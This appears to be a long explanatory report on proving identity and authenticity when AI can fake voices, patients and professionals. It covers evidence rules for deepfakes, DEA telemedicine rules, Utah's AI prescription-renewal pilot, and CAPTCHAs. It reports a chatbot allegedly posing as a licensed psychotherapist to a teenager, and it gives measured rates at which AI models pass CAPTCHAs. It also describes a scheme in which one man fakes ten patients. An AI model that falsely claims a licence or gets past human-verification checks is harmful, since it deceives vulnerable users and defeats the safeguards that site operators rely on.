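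| | A thief used her account | Her agent followed instructions | Her agent exceeded them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the lease bind Marsh? | No, unless she led the supplier to trust the signer or kept the oven | Yes | Probably, unless the supplier knew or should have known |
| Who has to prove what? | The supplier, that the click was her act | The supplier, that the agent was hers | The supplier, that the agent was hers, and Marsh, that she has a defence such as mistake |
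| Which record would help most? | Where the oven went | Her instructions | Her instructions and what the supplier's website showed the agent |

### What remains when the records can be fake

The supplier would probably offer its login records and perhaps a recorded call in which a woman with Marsh's voice confirms the order. An employee with the right access can alter login records, and even accurate records identify only a password and a device. The speaker on the recording could be a thief using a clone of Marsh's voice. Someone at the supplier could also have forged the recording after the dispute began, to strengthen a weak case.

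A cryptographic timestamp can tell these last two apart. If the supplier had sent a fingerprint of the recording (a short code computed from the file) to an independent timestamping service on the day of the call, the timestamp would show that the recording was not made later. It would not help to identify the caller, because a recording of a thief's call could be timestamped too.

The other useful evidence comes from people with no stake in the case. The telephone company can show whether the supplier rang Marsh's number, her bank can show whether she paid the first month's rent, and the haulier can show where the oven went. If Marsh had complained about the new lease in an email to her accountant before the dispute, the email would show that she knew about it, and whether someone had imitated her voice would matter much less. These records can also be wrong, but a thief would have to tamper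 with several organizations' systems to make them all agree.

### How a voice gets into evidence

US federal courts admit an exhibit if the party offering it produces enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. Judge Jesse Furman, who chairs the committee that drafts amendments to the federal evidence rules, describes this as a low standard in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026). A judge who doubts a recording should still admit it if a reasonable jury could find it genuine, and the jurors then decide whether to believe it. Courts can admit login records without a witness because Rule 902(13) accepts a qualified person's written certificate that a computer process produced them.

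Rule 901(b) gives examples of what is enough. Under 901(b)(5), a witness may identify a voice that she has heard "at any time" in circumstances that connect it with the speaker. She does not have to be an expert, and may have heard the voice only once, in person or on a recording, before or after the disputed call. A clerk who spoke to Marsh last year could therefore identify her as the caller. But listeners match a good clone with its source almost as readily as they match two real recordings of one speaker, so the clerk's identification does little to distinguish a real caller from a clone. Cross-examination, the usual remedy for bad testimony, also works poorly here, because the clerk is honest and is right that the voice sounds like Marsh's.

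Rule 901(b)(6) covers outgoing calls. The supplier would need to show that it rang the number assigned to Marsh at the time, and that the circumstances, including how the person who answered identified herself, indicate that Marsh answered. The rule relies mainly on the telephone company having assigned that number to Marsh, so a thief who cloned her voice would also need to take over her number. But if her own AI assistant answered and gave her name, the circumstances would wrongly suggest that Marsh had answered.

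For calls to a business, the rule requires only that the caller rang the business's number and discussed something it reasonably handles by telephone. A call answered by an AI receptionist meets that test as easily as one answered by a human. The drafters were stricter about incoming calls, explaining in their notes that a caller's claim to be someone is not enough. The supplier would need other evidence, such as the caller's knowledge of facts that few people besides Marsh would know.

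### The Mendones videos

In 2025 a California judge, Victoria Kolakowski, concluded that exhibits in a housing dispute were deepfakes. The plaintiffs, Ariel and Maridol Mendones, had no lawyer and were asking the court to decide in their favour without a trial. Legal Futures' *The next frontier of AI in the courts* reports that Kolakowski found the people in their videos monotone and "generally robotic", and noted that they did not pause where a speaker normally would. One woman's mouth did not match her words.

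On July 11 the judge ordered the plaintiffs to answer questions and submit declarations about the exhibits, according to eDiscovery Today's *Deepfake Videos and Images Lead to Terminating Sanctions* (2025). According to EDRM, an organization for electronic evidence specialists, they replied that a video came from an iPhone 6 Plus running version 12.5.5 of Apple's software. The judge pointed out that Apple's AI features arrived with version 18 and need a much newer phone. She ended the lawsuit as a sanction in September. In November she upheld that decision, which by then covered text messages as well as videos, according to Mealey's *Judge Terminates Case Of Pro Se Plaintiffs She Says Submitted AI-Altered Evidence* (2025).

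The case is good evidence that courts already have the power to punish people who submit fakes, but much weaker evidence that courts will detect them. The videos were poor enough for a judge to recognise as fakes unaided, and the story about the telephone could be checked against Apple's product list. A careful forger would have used a better tool and named a newer phone. The dispute also ended before trial, so no juror had to judge the videos.

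### The draft rule on deepfakes

The Advisory Committee has a working draft of a new Rule 901(c) for evidence that one side claims was made with generative AI. The challenger would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that the item was fabricated, in whole or in part. If the challenger does so, the judge would admit the item only if the party offering it shows that it is more likely than not authentic.

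Suppose the judge in Marsh's case thinks there is a 40% chance that the recorded call is genuine, and that a reasonable jury could go either way. He should admit it under the current rule, but under the draft he would exclude it if Marsh had first offered real grounds for suspicion. The clerk's recognition of her voice would not normally be enough to get the recording admitted because, according to the draft's explanatory note, a witness with knowledge may sincerely believe that a deepfake is real.

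A recording can be suspect for reasons other than its sound. Brinsa (2026), in *Proof Is Becoming a Subscription*, describes eight grounds for suspicion that the committee's reporter, the law professor Daniel Capra, has proposed to list in the note. They include missing metadata, inconsistent timestamps, the absence of the original file and gaps in the record of who held it. By Brinsa's count, at most two of the eight concern anything a person could see or hear. Marsh could point out that the supplier has only a copy of the recording and that the telephone company has no record of the call. Brinsa worries that such grounds help whoever controls a file's history, which in Marsh's case is the supplier.

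A requirement to show grounds also protects genuine evidence. As people learn about deepfakes, a guilty party finds it easier to dismiss a real recording as fake, an effect known as the *liar's dividend*. Furman's report cites a criminal case in which the court refused to let the defence demonstrate how easily anyone can fake text messages, because nothing tied the demonstration to the messages in evidence. It also cites a civil case in which the court threw out a verdict after the winning side's lawyer told the jury, without any basis, that the plaintiff's videos were "manufactured".

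Canadian judges are reaching similar results without a new rule. *What the Canadian Judicial Council Says About AI and Deepfake Evidence* (Lee, 2026), by a defence lawyer, describes the Council's guidance, which applies existing law on authentication and reliability. The article refers to an Ontario case in which the court accepted that deepfakes are improving but rejected unsupported claims that someone had manipulated police body-camera footage.

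### The draft rule on AI output

Proposed Rule 707 deals with evidence openly presented as AI output. Suppose the supplier's clerk runs the disputed call through voice-matching software and gets a 94% match with Marsh. If a forensic expert relied on that result, Rule 702 would require the supplier to show that the method is reliable and that the expert applied it properly. But the clerk only ran the software, and it is unclear whether Rule 702 applies to her.

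Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026) gives a starker example from the law professor Jeffrey Bellin, that no evidence rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT concluded the defendant was guilty. Bellin thinks existing rules can otherwise cope with AI, including forgeries, and looks to hearsay law to close this gap. The committee doubts that hearsay law fits, because its remedy is cross-examination and nobody can cross-examine a program.

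The version of Rule 707 that the committee published for comment would have applied the Rule 702 tests to any "machine-generated" evidence offered without an expert. It exempted the output of simple scientific instruments, as *On the Potential Abrogation of Federal Rule of Evidence 901(b)(9)* notes, but most commenters still thought "machine-generated" was too broad. They disagreed about whether a court should ever admit AI output without an expert to explain it. The committee's redraft covers only AI and requires advance notice. It also normally requires an expert, although in exceptional circumstances a judge could rely on other proof, such as convincing validation tests. A commercial voice-matching tool would need published error rates for telephone recordings like the one in the case, and its supplier would have to find someone who could explain them.

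### Where the proposals stand

Neither rule is in force. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee voted 8–1 in May 2025 to publish Rule 707, with the Justice Department dissenting, and that the comment period ended in February 2026. On May 7 the committee decided not to seek new comments on the redraft until it had heard from technical experts. It has never published Rule 901(c) for comment. The committee met with its experts in Boston on October 15. *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*, from the legal news service Law360, has since described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the AI project.

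A separate proposal to amend Rule 104 would make "more likely than not" the default standard when a judge decides whether evidence is admissible, according to U.S. Courts' *Request for Comments on Proposed Amendments to the Federal Rules and Forms* (2026). The default would apply only where the rules do not provide otherwise. Rule 901 sets a lower standard, which would still apply to a disputed recording. The proposal is open for comment until February 15, 2027.

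The committee's main reason for waiting is that deepfake disputes are rare. In January 2026 the Federal Judicial Center, the courts' research agency, surveyed federal judges and received 931 responses. Only 15 judges, or 1.6%, reported that a litigant had challenged a photograph, video or recording as a deepfake, and most of those had seen it once. *Federal Judges Set Bar for Deepfake Evidence Challenges*, from the court reporting vendor Esquire Solutions, summarizes the responses as showing that a bare "deepfake" objection would fail in most federal courtrooms. That supports the committee's view that current practice can handle the few challenges that arise. Because it writes rules slowly and the technology changes quickly, the committee plans to refine Rule 901(c) and keep it ready in case judges need it.

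Critics reply that the survey can count only fakes that somebody questioned, and a good fake may go unquestioned. Brinsa describes a Texas case in which an informant gave the government fabricated recordings that helped to produce a federal indictment. The government later had the case dismissed, and the truth emerged in open court only when a judge sentenced the informant for obstruction. The committee learned of the case because one judge mentioned it in the survey. Nobody has established that AI produced the recordings, so the case is limited evidence about deepfakes, but it shows that a fabrication can contribute to an indictment before anyone tests it. The survey also omits state courts, where most family disputes take place. A Virginia state judge has called family cases a hotbed for fabricated images.

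Because the threshold for admission is low, jurors largely decide whether evidence is authentic, and critics doubt that they can. The law professor Delfino (2025) warns that established ways of authenticating evidence, such as witness testimony and metadata, may miss AI manipulation. She had earlier proposed that judges rather than juries decide whether evidence is authentic, and she told Law360 (*Courts' 'Wait And See' On Deepfake Rule Gets Mixed Reviews*) that the committee had dismissed the proposal "out of hand".

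New evidence supports the doubt about jurors but complicates Delfino's remedy of moving the decision from the jury to the judge. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) describes a study in which 1,783 adults, including judges and lawyers, sorted 28 images, videos, audio clips and texts into real and AI-made. They did slightly worse than guessing overall, and no better than guessing on audio. Legal training did not help, so Delfino's remedy would gain little if the judge simply watched and listened. The judge's advantage would have to come from hearing experts and examining a file's history. Participants could do neither, which limits how far the result applies to a trial.

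People also tended to accept fake audio as genuine and to reject genuine video as fake. A stricter test for admitting evidence addresses the first mistake but doesn't help a party whose real video the jury disbelieves, so judges would also have to stop lawyers from making baseless claims that evidence is fake.

Wang, Cerrone and Sevier would make it easier to trigger the stricter test. A challenger would need only a specific, articulable reason to believe that AI had generated or materially altered the item, whereas the committee's draft requires enough evidence to support a finding that it had. The difference could decide the case for a defendant who notices a wrong timestamp but cannot pay an expert to explain it. However, a wealthy litigant could also more easily force an opponent to defend every recording, which the committee wanted to avoid. A judge could limit the abuse by rejecting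 reasons that would apply equally to any digital file.

Keeping a finished Rule 901(c) in reserve would leave courts waiting years for it after a decision that they urgently need it, however common deepfakes are. The rule would have to pass through the same stages as Rule 707, including six months of public comment. In May 2026, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* estimated that Rule 707 was more than three years from taking effect at the earliest. The committee did not treat publishing Rule 707 as a commitment to adopt it, so it could publish Rule 901(c) on the same terms in 2027 and complete the comment period before the need is proven.

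## Prescribing medicine at a distance

A notary certifies that a particular person signed willingly. A doctor who prescribes a drug certifies more, because the pharmacist takes her signature to mean that she has considered this patient and judged that he should have this medicine. The pharmacist was not there, so he has to trust that the patient exists and described his condition truthfully, and that a licensed human being used her judgement. A visit to the doctor's office used to supply evidence of both. AI can now be used to invent the patient or replace the doctor's judgement, and a safeguard against one may not prevent the other.

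### The visit that Congress required

Ryan Haight died at 18 of an overdose of Vicodin, an opioid painkiller. He had bought it from an online pharmacy with a prescription from a doctor who had never examined him in person. In 2008 Congress passed the Ryan Haight Online Pharmacy Consumer Protection Act, which applies to *controlled substances*, the drugs that federal law restricts because people abuse them. The government sorts these drugs into five schedules. Schedule I drugs have no accepted medical use. Schedule II contains the most tightly restricted medicines, such as oxycodone and the stimulant Adderall, and the restrictions loosen from there to Schedule V.

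The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) administers the act. Its newest rule under the act, *Special Registrations for Telemedicine and Limited State Telemedicine Registrations* (2026), explains that a doctor may not prescribe controlled substances over the internet unless she has examined the patient in person at least once. She must also prescribe for a legitimate medical purpose and in the usual course of professional practice.

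Haight was a real patient with a human doctor. Congress was worried about doctors who did not examine their patients, and it used an in-person visit as a proxy for an examination. The visit also proved that the patient physically existed and the doctor was human, which nobody doubted in 2008. The act does not say how thorough the examination must be, and one visit meets the requirement permanently. Under the new rule, doctors who prescribe only to patients they have already examined in person need no extra registration. An impostor who takes over such a patient's video account therefore avoids the new federal checks, much as an impostor can skip a remote notary's document check by posing as someone the notary knows.

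The act also lists seven situations in which a doctor may prescribe by telemedicine without examining the patient in person herself, which DEA's *Telemedicine Prescribing of Controlled Substances* (2023) sets out. In two of them another professional is nearby, because the patient is in a registered hospital or clinic, or is with another registered practitioner. Three others cover Indian health programmes, declared public health emergencies and medical emergencies among veterans. Under the remaining two, regulators can define further circumstances or give doctors a "special registration".

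The DEA took 18 years to create that registration, although Congress told it to in 2008 and again in 2018. In March 2020, because of the pandemic, the agency let doctors prescribe controlled substances without an in-person visit, and then extended the arrangement four times. Its 2023 proposal for permanent rules drew 38,369 public comments. For more than six years, American doctors have prescribed stimulants and opioids to people they have seen only on a screen.

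Opinions differ on what happened as a result. The American Hospital Association's *AHA Comments on DEA Proposed Rule on Special Registrations for Telemedicine Prescribing* (2025) states that data showed no increased risk of *diversion*, the movement of legal drugs into illegal hands. *New DEA rule changes how you can get Xanax, Adderall via telehealth* (Backus, 2026) reports that Dan Reck, who runs a company that treats opioid addiction, warned at a 2023 DEA hearing that some online-only providers would become "buprenorphine mills" without regular visits and drug tests. Buprenorphine is an opioid that doctors use to treat addiction to stronger ones. Both the association and Reck had something at stake, since hospitals sell telemedicine and Reck's company competes with online clinics.

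### The rule of December 2026

DEA's permanent rule, published on December 2, takes effect on January 1, 2027. A doctor with an ordinary DEA registration can apply for a Telemedicine Prescribing Registration, which covers Schedules III to V, including the anxiety drug Xanax. An Advanced Telemedicine Prescribing Registration adds Schedule II. Only specialists can get it, and *Telehealth Stimulant Prescribing Survives the DEA's Final Rule* (Kuntz, 2026) lists seven fields: psychiatry, hospice care, palliative care, long-term care, paediatrics, neurology and oncology. Some nurse practitioners and physician assistants also qualify. The doctor needs a separate State Telemedicine Registration from DEA for each state where she treats patients, and each one costs $55 every three years.

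The temporary permission lasts until August 15, 2027, though some press reports imply that doctors will need the new registration from January 1. A doctor who applies by August 15 can go on prescribing while DEA considers her application. The agency expects to open its application system around June 15.

The doctor must also check the *prescription drug monitoring programme* (PDMP), a state database that records which controlled drugs pharmacies have supplied to each named patient. DEA had proposed that doctors eventually check every state's database. The American Hospital Association calculated that this would take a psychiatrist over 1,400 hours a year, by multiplying an estimated 22 hours for one state by 64 states and territories. That overstates the burden, because 31 states already share data with more than 30 others and one search can cover several states. DEA still agreed that a nationwide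 check was impracticable.

| January 2025 proposal | Final rule |
|---|---|
| After three years, check the databases of all states and territories | Check the patient's state, the doctor's state, states that share data with either, and any state where the doctor has reason to believe the patient could fill the prescription |
| Telemedicine prescriptions must make up less than half of a doctor's Schedule II prescriptions | Dropped |
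| Doctor and patient must be in the same state for Schedule II drugs | Dropped |
| Online platforms must register | Dropped |
| Doctor keeps a photographic record of the patient presenting a federal or state identity card | Kept in a looser form |

The photographic record matters most for synthetic patients. The hospital association had asked DEA to delete it, arguing that it would intrude on privacy, had not been shown to reduce diversion, and went beyond what anyone expects of a doctor in an examination room. DEA kept an identity requirement but relaxed it. According to the American Medical Association's *DEA strikes balance in telemedicine rule for controlled substances*, patients may now use photo identification not issued by a government, and there is more time to adapt record systems. ATA Action (2026), the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, reports that clinicians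 must store the identity records in patients' charts starting January 1, 2028.

Video protects less well against false identities than an examination room does. A patient can give a false name in either setting, but in an examination room he has to appear in person, and staff may recognize him if he returns under another name. On video, his face may also be fake. A stored picture doesn't prevent that, but it gives investigators something to examine later.

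The DEA's executive summary of the rule does not mention AI or invented patients. The agency describes its safeguards as measures against diversion, and their drafters may not have considered how they would work against AI.

### One man with ten invented patients

Suppose a man wants to get Adderall so he can sell it. He invents ten patients, each with a name, a birth date and a forged identity card, and books appointments for them at ten online clinics. On each video call, he uses software to put a different face over his own and tells the doctor that he has attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD).

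No blood test or scan confirms ADHD, so the doctor relies on the patient's history, questionnaires and what she observes. Patients have always been able to lie, and a student who has read the list of symptoms can recite them. A language model makes it easy for one man to pose as ten patients, because it can invent a consistent childhood, job and school record for each and prompt him with answers during the call. He probably still has to attend each appointment himself, since most people who held live video calls with AI agents noticed within seconds that they were talking to an AI.

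The safeguards do different things against him and against an ordinary "doctor shopper", who visits several doctors under his own name.

| Safeguard | One man uses his own name at ten clinics | One man invents ten patients |
|---|---|---|
| Drug-monitoring check | Reveals his earlier prescriptions | Shows a clean record for each name |
| Photo identity on video | His card is genuine | Catches him only if someone tests the card |
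| Pharmacist checks identity at collection | His card is genuine | He needs ten forged cards or ten helpers |
| Urine test | Shows whether he takes the drug | He must give a sample for every name |
| Platform compares its accounts | Finds one name | May find one device or address behind several names |
| Pharmacies report totals | Ten prescriptions are too few to notice | The same |

Drug-monitoring databases detect patterns of prescriptions under one name, so they work well only against someone who keeps using the same name. A new patient with no record of controlled drugs looks like most healthy adults. Even the nationwide check that the DEA abandoned would have returned ten clean records. The new duty to check any state where the patient might fill a prescription depends largely on the patient's own account of where he travels, and he can leave states out.

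Impersonating ten real people would also harm them. The database would list each of them as a user of stimulants, and their own doctors might then refuse them medicine they need.

The identity record is meant to show who the person is, but a clinic that only files a picture of the card will not notice a good forgery. Accepting cards that no government issued helps honest patients who have no licence or passport, but it also lets the man show a card from an invented employer, and the doctor has nothing to compare it with. If he uses ten clinics, each will keep its picture in its own chart, and an investigator would need some other reason to compare them.

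Someone has to receive the pills, so a pharmacy can check a patient's identity in a way that a doctor on video cannot. DEA's *Expansion of Buprenorphine Treatment via Telemedicine Encounter* (2025) requires a pharmacist to verify the patient's identity before filling a buprenorphine prescription that follows a remote consultation. It also lets doctors provide this treatment by telephone alone, and an AI with a synthetic voice could pose as the patient on such a call. The regulators may not have been thinking of AI, but they combined the weakest form of consultation with an identity check when the drug is dispensed. That design would suit stimulants too. It is weaker if the pharmacy posts the pills, or if a helper collects them for a patient who is supposedly ill at home.

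Reck's combination of regular visits and laboratory tests would catch more. An invented patient cannot give a urine sample, and a man who sells every pill will test negative for the drug unless he takes one before the test. But visits are a heavy burden for honest patients. Sid Khurana, a psychiatrist in Las Vegas, told Backus that a patient of his in rural Nevada might have to drive six hours.

Online platforms may be the best placed to spot the man. If several of his patients use one company, it can see whether they share a phone, a payment card or a delivery address. DEA argued in its 2025 proposal that poor oversight by platforms allowed doctor shopping, and that platforms may have a financial interest in more prescriptions. It then dropped platform registration from the final rule. Platforms can still look for such links, but DEA has no platform registration to revoke under the rule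 if they don't.

The DEA could restore much of the proof that an in-person visit used to provide without requiring the visit. For a first Schedule II prescription to a patient the doctor doesn't know, it could require either a signed digital credential, such as a mobile driver's licence, or one identity check at any pharmacy. The patient would have to travel no farther than the pharmacy where he collects the drug. Neither check would detect a real patient who lies about his symptoms, so the doctor would still have to judge whether he is telling the truth.

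### What counts as a doctor's judgement

US law required professional judgement in prescribing long before anyone could automate it. In *United States v. Moore* (1975) the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a doctor who had prescribed methadone in huge quantities, given patients inadequate physical examinations or none, and ignored the results of the tests he did make. The court concluded that he had acted as a large-scale "pusher" and not as a physician. Under DEA regulations, a controlled-drug prescription is valid only if an "individual practitioner" issues it in the usual course of professional practice.

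The pharmacist can check the doctor's registration and signature, but not the reasoning behind the prescription. Some rules for electronic prescriptions tie the signature to the doctor by requiring her to prove her identity before she receives signing credentials, then sign with two factors, such as a password and a physical token. She may not share them with "any other person". The drafters were thinking of a nurse or a receptionist. A doctor who gave an AI agent her password and the token's codes would not have shared them with a person, although the DEA could still suspend her registration for failing to keep them secure.

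The signing system also makes her authenticate separately for each patient. This slows her down a little but does not make her read the chart.

Clinicians can sign prescriptions without attending to the patient, with or without AI. In November 2025 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted the founder and the clinical president of Done, an online ADHD company, over a scheme to distribute Adderall through prescriptions that all carried the name of a licensed clinician. Prosecutors said that the company had pressed its clinicians to prescribe stimulants to people who did not qualify, kept first appointments short and automated refill requests.

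### Approval in ten seconds

Suppose an AI system interviews patients by text message, reads their records and drafts a decision for each. A doctor who approves a draft every ten seconds would approve 2,880 in an eight-hour day, and each pharmacy would receive a prescription with the doctor's genuine signature.

DEA's rule would stop the simplest version of this for controlled drugs, because the doctor normally has to communicate with the patient over live video. She could still let an AI conduct most of the conversation and appear only at the end. If she sent an animated copy of herself, the patient would have no easy way to tell. The rule requires patients to show identification, but a patient can only look up the doctor's name in a licensing register, which doesn't show whether she is the person on the screen. ATA Action notes with approval that DEA set no new limits on how many patients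 a clinician may treat, so 2,880 approvals a day would not exceed any limit in the rule.

For other drugs, state law and professional standards decide how much attention a prescriber must give. Evidence from health insurance suggests that reviewers can reach such speeds. ProPublica reported in 2023 that doctors at the insurer Cigna had spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each of 300,000 claims they refused over two months, after software had sorted the claims for them. Cigna disputed the report and described the process as a way to speed up payment.

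Approving a prescription quickly does not prove bad judgement. A doctor who has treated a man's blood pressure for ten years may need only a few seconds to renew his tablets, because she did the thinking earlier. A few seconds is much weaker evidence of judgement when the patient is a stranger and she has only the machine's summary. A rule setting a minimum time would also be easy to evade, since she could leave the page open while doing something else.

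A regulator would learn more from how many errors a doctor catches than from how often she agrees with the software. A clinic could mix deliberately faulty drafts into her queue, such as a renewal for a patient whose kidneys have since failed, and hold them back from the pharmacy. If she approves nine out of ten of the faulty drafts, her review adds almost no protection. Suppose that 50 in every 10,000 real drafts contain a dangerous error. A doctor who catches one error in ten lets 45 of them through, and one who catches seven in ten lets 15 through. Both would agree with the software more than 99% of the time, so a regulator could not tell them apart by their agreement rates.

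Some states now explicitly require human judgement when AI takes part. An Illinois law of August 2025 bars AI systems from making therapeutic decisions and requires a licensed professional to review and approve any treatment plan they generate. This makes the professional responsible, but a ten-second approval may satisfy the law unless someone defines what a review involves. Otherwise, malpractice suits and licensing boards deal with careless approval mainly after harm occurs. Criminal law covers fewer cases, because the Supreme Court held in *Ruan v. United States* (2022) that prosecutors must prove that a doctor knew she was prescribing without authorization, or intended to.

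### Utah removes the doctor

In January 2026, Utah began openly allowing an AI system from the company Doctronic to renew prescriptions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), the patient confirms that she lives in Utah, picks a drug from a list, answers some questions and pays $4.

The list contains about 190 medicines for long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and asthma. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026), which runs the pilot, it excludes controlled substances, injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Fake patients are therefore much less of a worry than in the Adderall case, because the system renews existing prescriptions and few criminals would have a reason to invent a patient to get drugs like these.

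In each group of medicines, Doctronic's physicians review the first 250 requests before the prescriptions go to a pharmacy, and the next 1,000 afterwards. After that, the system works alone and refers a case to a clinician only when its own rules require it.

The legal basis is a "regulatory sandbox", in which the state sets aside some of its rules for a company testing a new technology. The Utah legislature gave the Office the power to do this. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) calls Doctronic the first AI to prescribe routine refills legally. In the same announcement, the state senator who sponsored the sandbox law says the pilot reflects the principle of "doctor, not device". That principle is hard to reconcile with a final stage in which no doctor sees an ordinary renewal.

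According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), neither state nor federal law technically allows AI programs to handle prescriptions. Utah waived its own requirements, but a state cannot repeal federal law. The pilot therefore depends partly on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which has signalled that it does not plan to intervene. A new commissioner could change that position.

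Doctronic reported to the state that it had 2,317 requests from January to September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The low share could mean that the system passes difficult cases to doctors, as it should, or that patients give up. The company also says there was 97% agreement with human doctors and no adverse events.

Both of those claims are weaker than they sound. If doctors approve 97% of routine renewals, a program that approved every request would also agree with them 97% of the time. The important figure is how often the AI renewed a drug that a doctor would have stopped. If one renewal in 200 caused harm, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing no adverse events in 600 renewals. The results rule out frequent serious harm, but the pilot would need many thousands of renewals to detect rare cases. Somebody would also have to follow the patients, since a woman who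 bleeds after taking a renewed blood thinner may never tell the company.

### The medical board's objection

Utah's medical licensing board wants the state to halt the pilot, Constantin reported in July (*Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board*, 2026). Members of the medical and pharmacy boards had earlier objected to some drugs on the list, including heart rhythm drugs, blood thinners, steroids and diuretics. Critics also objected that the AI doesn't have to see a patient's full medical record. It can work from a pharmacy dispensing history, which shows what the patient collected but not a recent kidney test or a hospital's decision to stop the drug.

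The Office answered in a memorandum of May 6. It accepted that the full record is better evidence and that such evidence matters most in long-term illness. But it argued that critics were comparing the AI with an ideal doctor. In ordinary practice, a covering clinician often works through a queue of refill requests with little individual review. Utah pharmacists may already supply up to 30 days of many medicines in an emergency without asking the prescriber. By one estimate, 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, so a strict rule would shut out many of the people the pilot is meant for. Going without medicine is also dangerous, and the Office cited an estimate that 125,000 American deaths a year are linked to patients not taking their drugs as prescribed.

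It therefore rejected a rule that would have required either the record or a free video appointment before any renewal. It recommended instead that Doctronic urge patients to accept one of the two, and that the company note the reasons of those who decline both.

The Office is right that the fair comparison is with actual practice. If renewals were often a formality, the human signature on them was poor evidence of judgement, and removing it loses less than the law implies. But two parts of the Office's argument are weak. It relies on physicians reviewing every renewal in the opening phase, but the pilot is designed to end that review. It also argues that the list already leaves out the drugs for which a full record matters most. Yet the list included certain blood thinners and the diuretic chlorthalidone, and in the same memorandum the Office proposes that patients have current laboratory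 results on file before renewing those blood thinners, and a blood test within 30 days of a first refill of chlorthalidone.

The Office's proposed safeguards are more specific than its general defence. It would remove the heart rhythm drug flecainide and similar medicines. Patients on blood thinners would answer questions about bruising, bleeding and planned surgery, and any worrying answer would send the case to a physician. They would start with a 30-day supply and see a physician at around 90 days. People on long-term prednisone would need a visit at 60 days. These measures would bring human judgement back where it probably matters most and leave routine renewals to the machine.

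An injured patient can also hold a human prescriber responsible. In its terms of service, Doctronic said it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", denied any doctor–patient relationship, and capped each claim at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. The Office objected that the company was in practice exercising the clinical judgement that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. It proposed deleting the malpractice waiver and barring the company from using the other two terms against patients in the pilot.

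That would protect patients who can prove harm, but it would not replace a licensing board's power to investigate a careless doctor and stop her from practising before she hurts anyone else. A program has no licence for the board to revoke, although the Office can end its agreement with Doctronic during the pilot. A permanent scheme would need a regulator with medical expertise and the power to suspend a system.

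### Chatbots that claim to hold a licence

Doctronic tells its users that they are dealing with AI, but other systems have claimed to be human professionals. State laws forbid a person to practise medicine or psychology, or to use a title such as "psychologist", without a licence. Their drafters assumed that anyone who claimed a licence would be a person the state could prosecute.

In October 2024, the mother of a 14-year-old Florida boy who had killed himself sued Character.AI, a company whose users talk to invented characters. She alleged, among other things, that its chatbot had presented itself to him as a licensed psychotherapist. The judge let most of her claims proceed in May 2025, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before trial. In August 2025, Texas's attorney general began investigating Character.AI and Meta over chatbots that posed as mental health professionals.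 Companies can answer that the characters are plainly fictional and carry warnings. That defence is weaker when the user is a child or the character gives a false licence number.

California closed the gap in its title laws with a statute that took effect on January 1, 2026. It applies the existing bans on misleading professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI, and covers any wording that implies a licensed human is providing the care. The licensing boards can enforce it. Falsely claiming a licence is unlawful whether or not anyone is harmed, and is easier to prove than an injury caused by a chatbot's advice. The statute doesn't stop a chatbot from giving the same advice without claiming a licence.

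### Making software a lawful prescriber

A bill in Congress would go further than Utah and change who counts as a prescriber. Under federal drug law, a prescription drug requires a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer it. The Healthy Technology Act, which Representative David Schweikert introduced in January 2025, would count an AI system as such a practitioner if a state authorizes the system to prescribe the drug and the FDA has approved or cleared the system.

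Of the bill's two conditions, state authorization would settle whether the public accepts a prescriber that is not human, and FDA review would test whether the system is safe and effective. Utah has given its authorization by waiver, without FDA review. The bill would amend the food and drug law but not the Controlled Substances Act, so DEA would still require an individual practitioner to prescribe stimulants and opioids.

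The bill would not settle who is liable when the software is wrong or who can suspend it, so a state that authorized an AI prescriber would have to answer both questions in its own statute. The state would also have to specify what evidence the system needs before renewing a prescription, since a doctor's licence comes with a duty to order a test when she does not know enough.

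## CAPTCHAs and the laws that rely on them

A pharmacist needs to know that a particular licensed person made a decision about a particular patient, but a website operator often needs to know only that a visitor is human. A company that gives away email accounts, for example, needs to know this because a program can open thousands of accounts an hour and a person can open only a few. The usual check is a CAPTCHA, a short test that a visitor must pass before filling in a form, logging in or buying something.

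Computer scientists formalized the CAPTCHA in 2003 as a test built on problems that people find easy and machines find hard. The name stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart", and a program takes the place of Turing's human judge. The test works only while machines lag behind people. *ACAPTCHA* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how machine learning closed that gap, first solving distorted text and then picture puzzles. The main suppliers changed the test in response. Google's reCAPTCHA v3 and Cloudflare's Turnstile now examine a visitor's behaviour and device, rather than relying on puzzles, to estimate the risk that the visit is abusive.

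Any program can tick a box marked "I am not a robot", so the site relies on other evidence, such as how the pointer moved and whether the browser has a normal history. Unlike a puzzle, which tests an ability, the resulting risk score measures how closely the visit resembles most others. Someone with strict privacy settings may therefore look suspicious, and an AI agent that runs in its owner's everyday browser may look normal.

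### How often AI passes

*HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on ten kinds of CAPTCHA on web pages, where each model had to click, drag and type as a visitor would. The four models that did best on plain pages had these average success rates.

| Model | Plain page | Distracting page | Harder versions | Clicks and drags checked too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% | 79% | 62% | 24% |
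| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 66% | 24% | 45% |
| GPT-5.4 | 70% | 70% | 37% | 26% |
| Grok 4 | 58% | 49% | 9% | 11% |

Four of the eight models tested transcribed distorted text perfectly, so the original kind of CAPTCHA no longer separates people from machines. The hardest task for the models was clicking icons in a given order, which the best model passed 55.5% of the time.

For the last column, the page accepted a right answer only if the clicks and drags fitted the intended way of solving the puzzle. Opus 4.6's score fell from 88% to 24% on the eight kinds of CAPTCHA with this check. That supports the suppliers' move from checking answers to checking behaviour, although Song and colleagues did not try to reproduce the detection systems that commercial sites run. Stronger models have also appeared since the results came out in June 2026.

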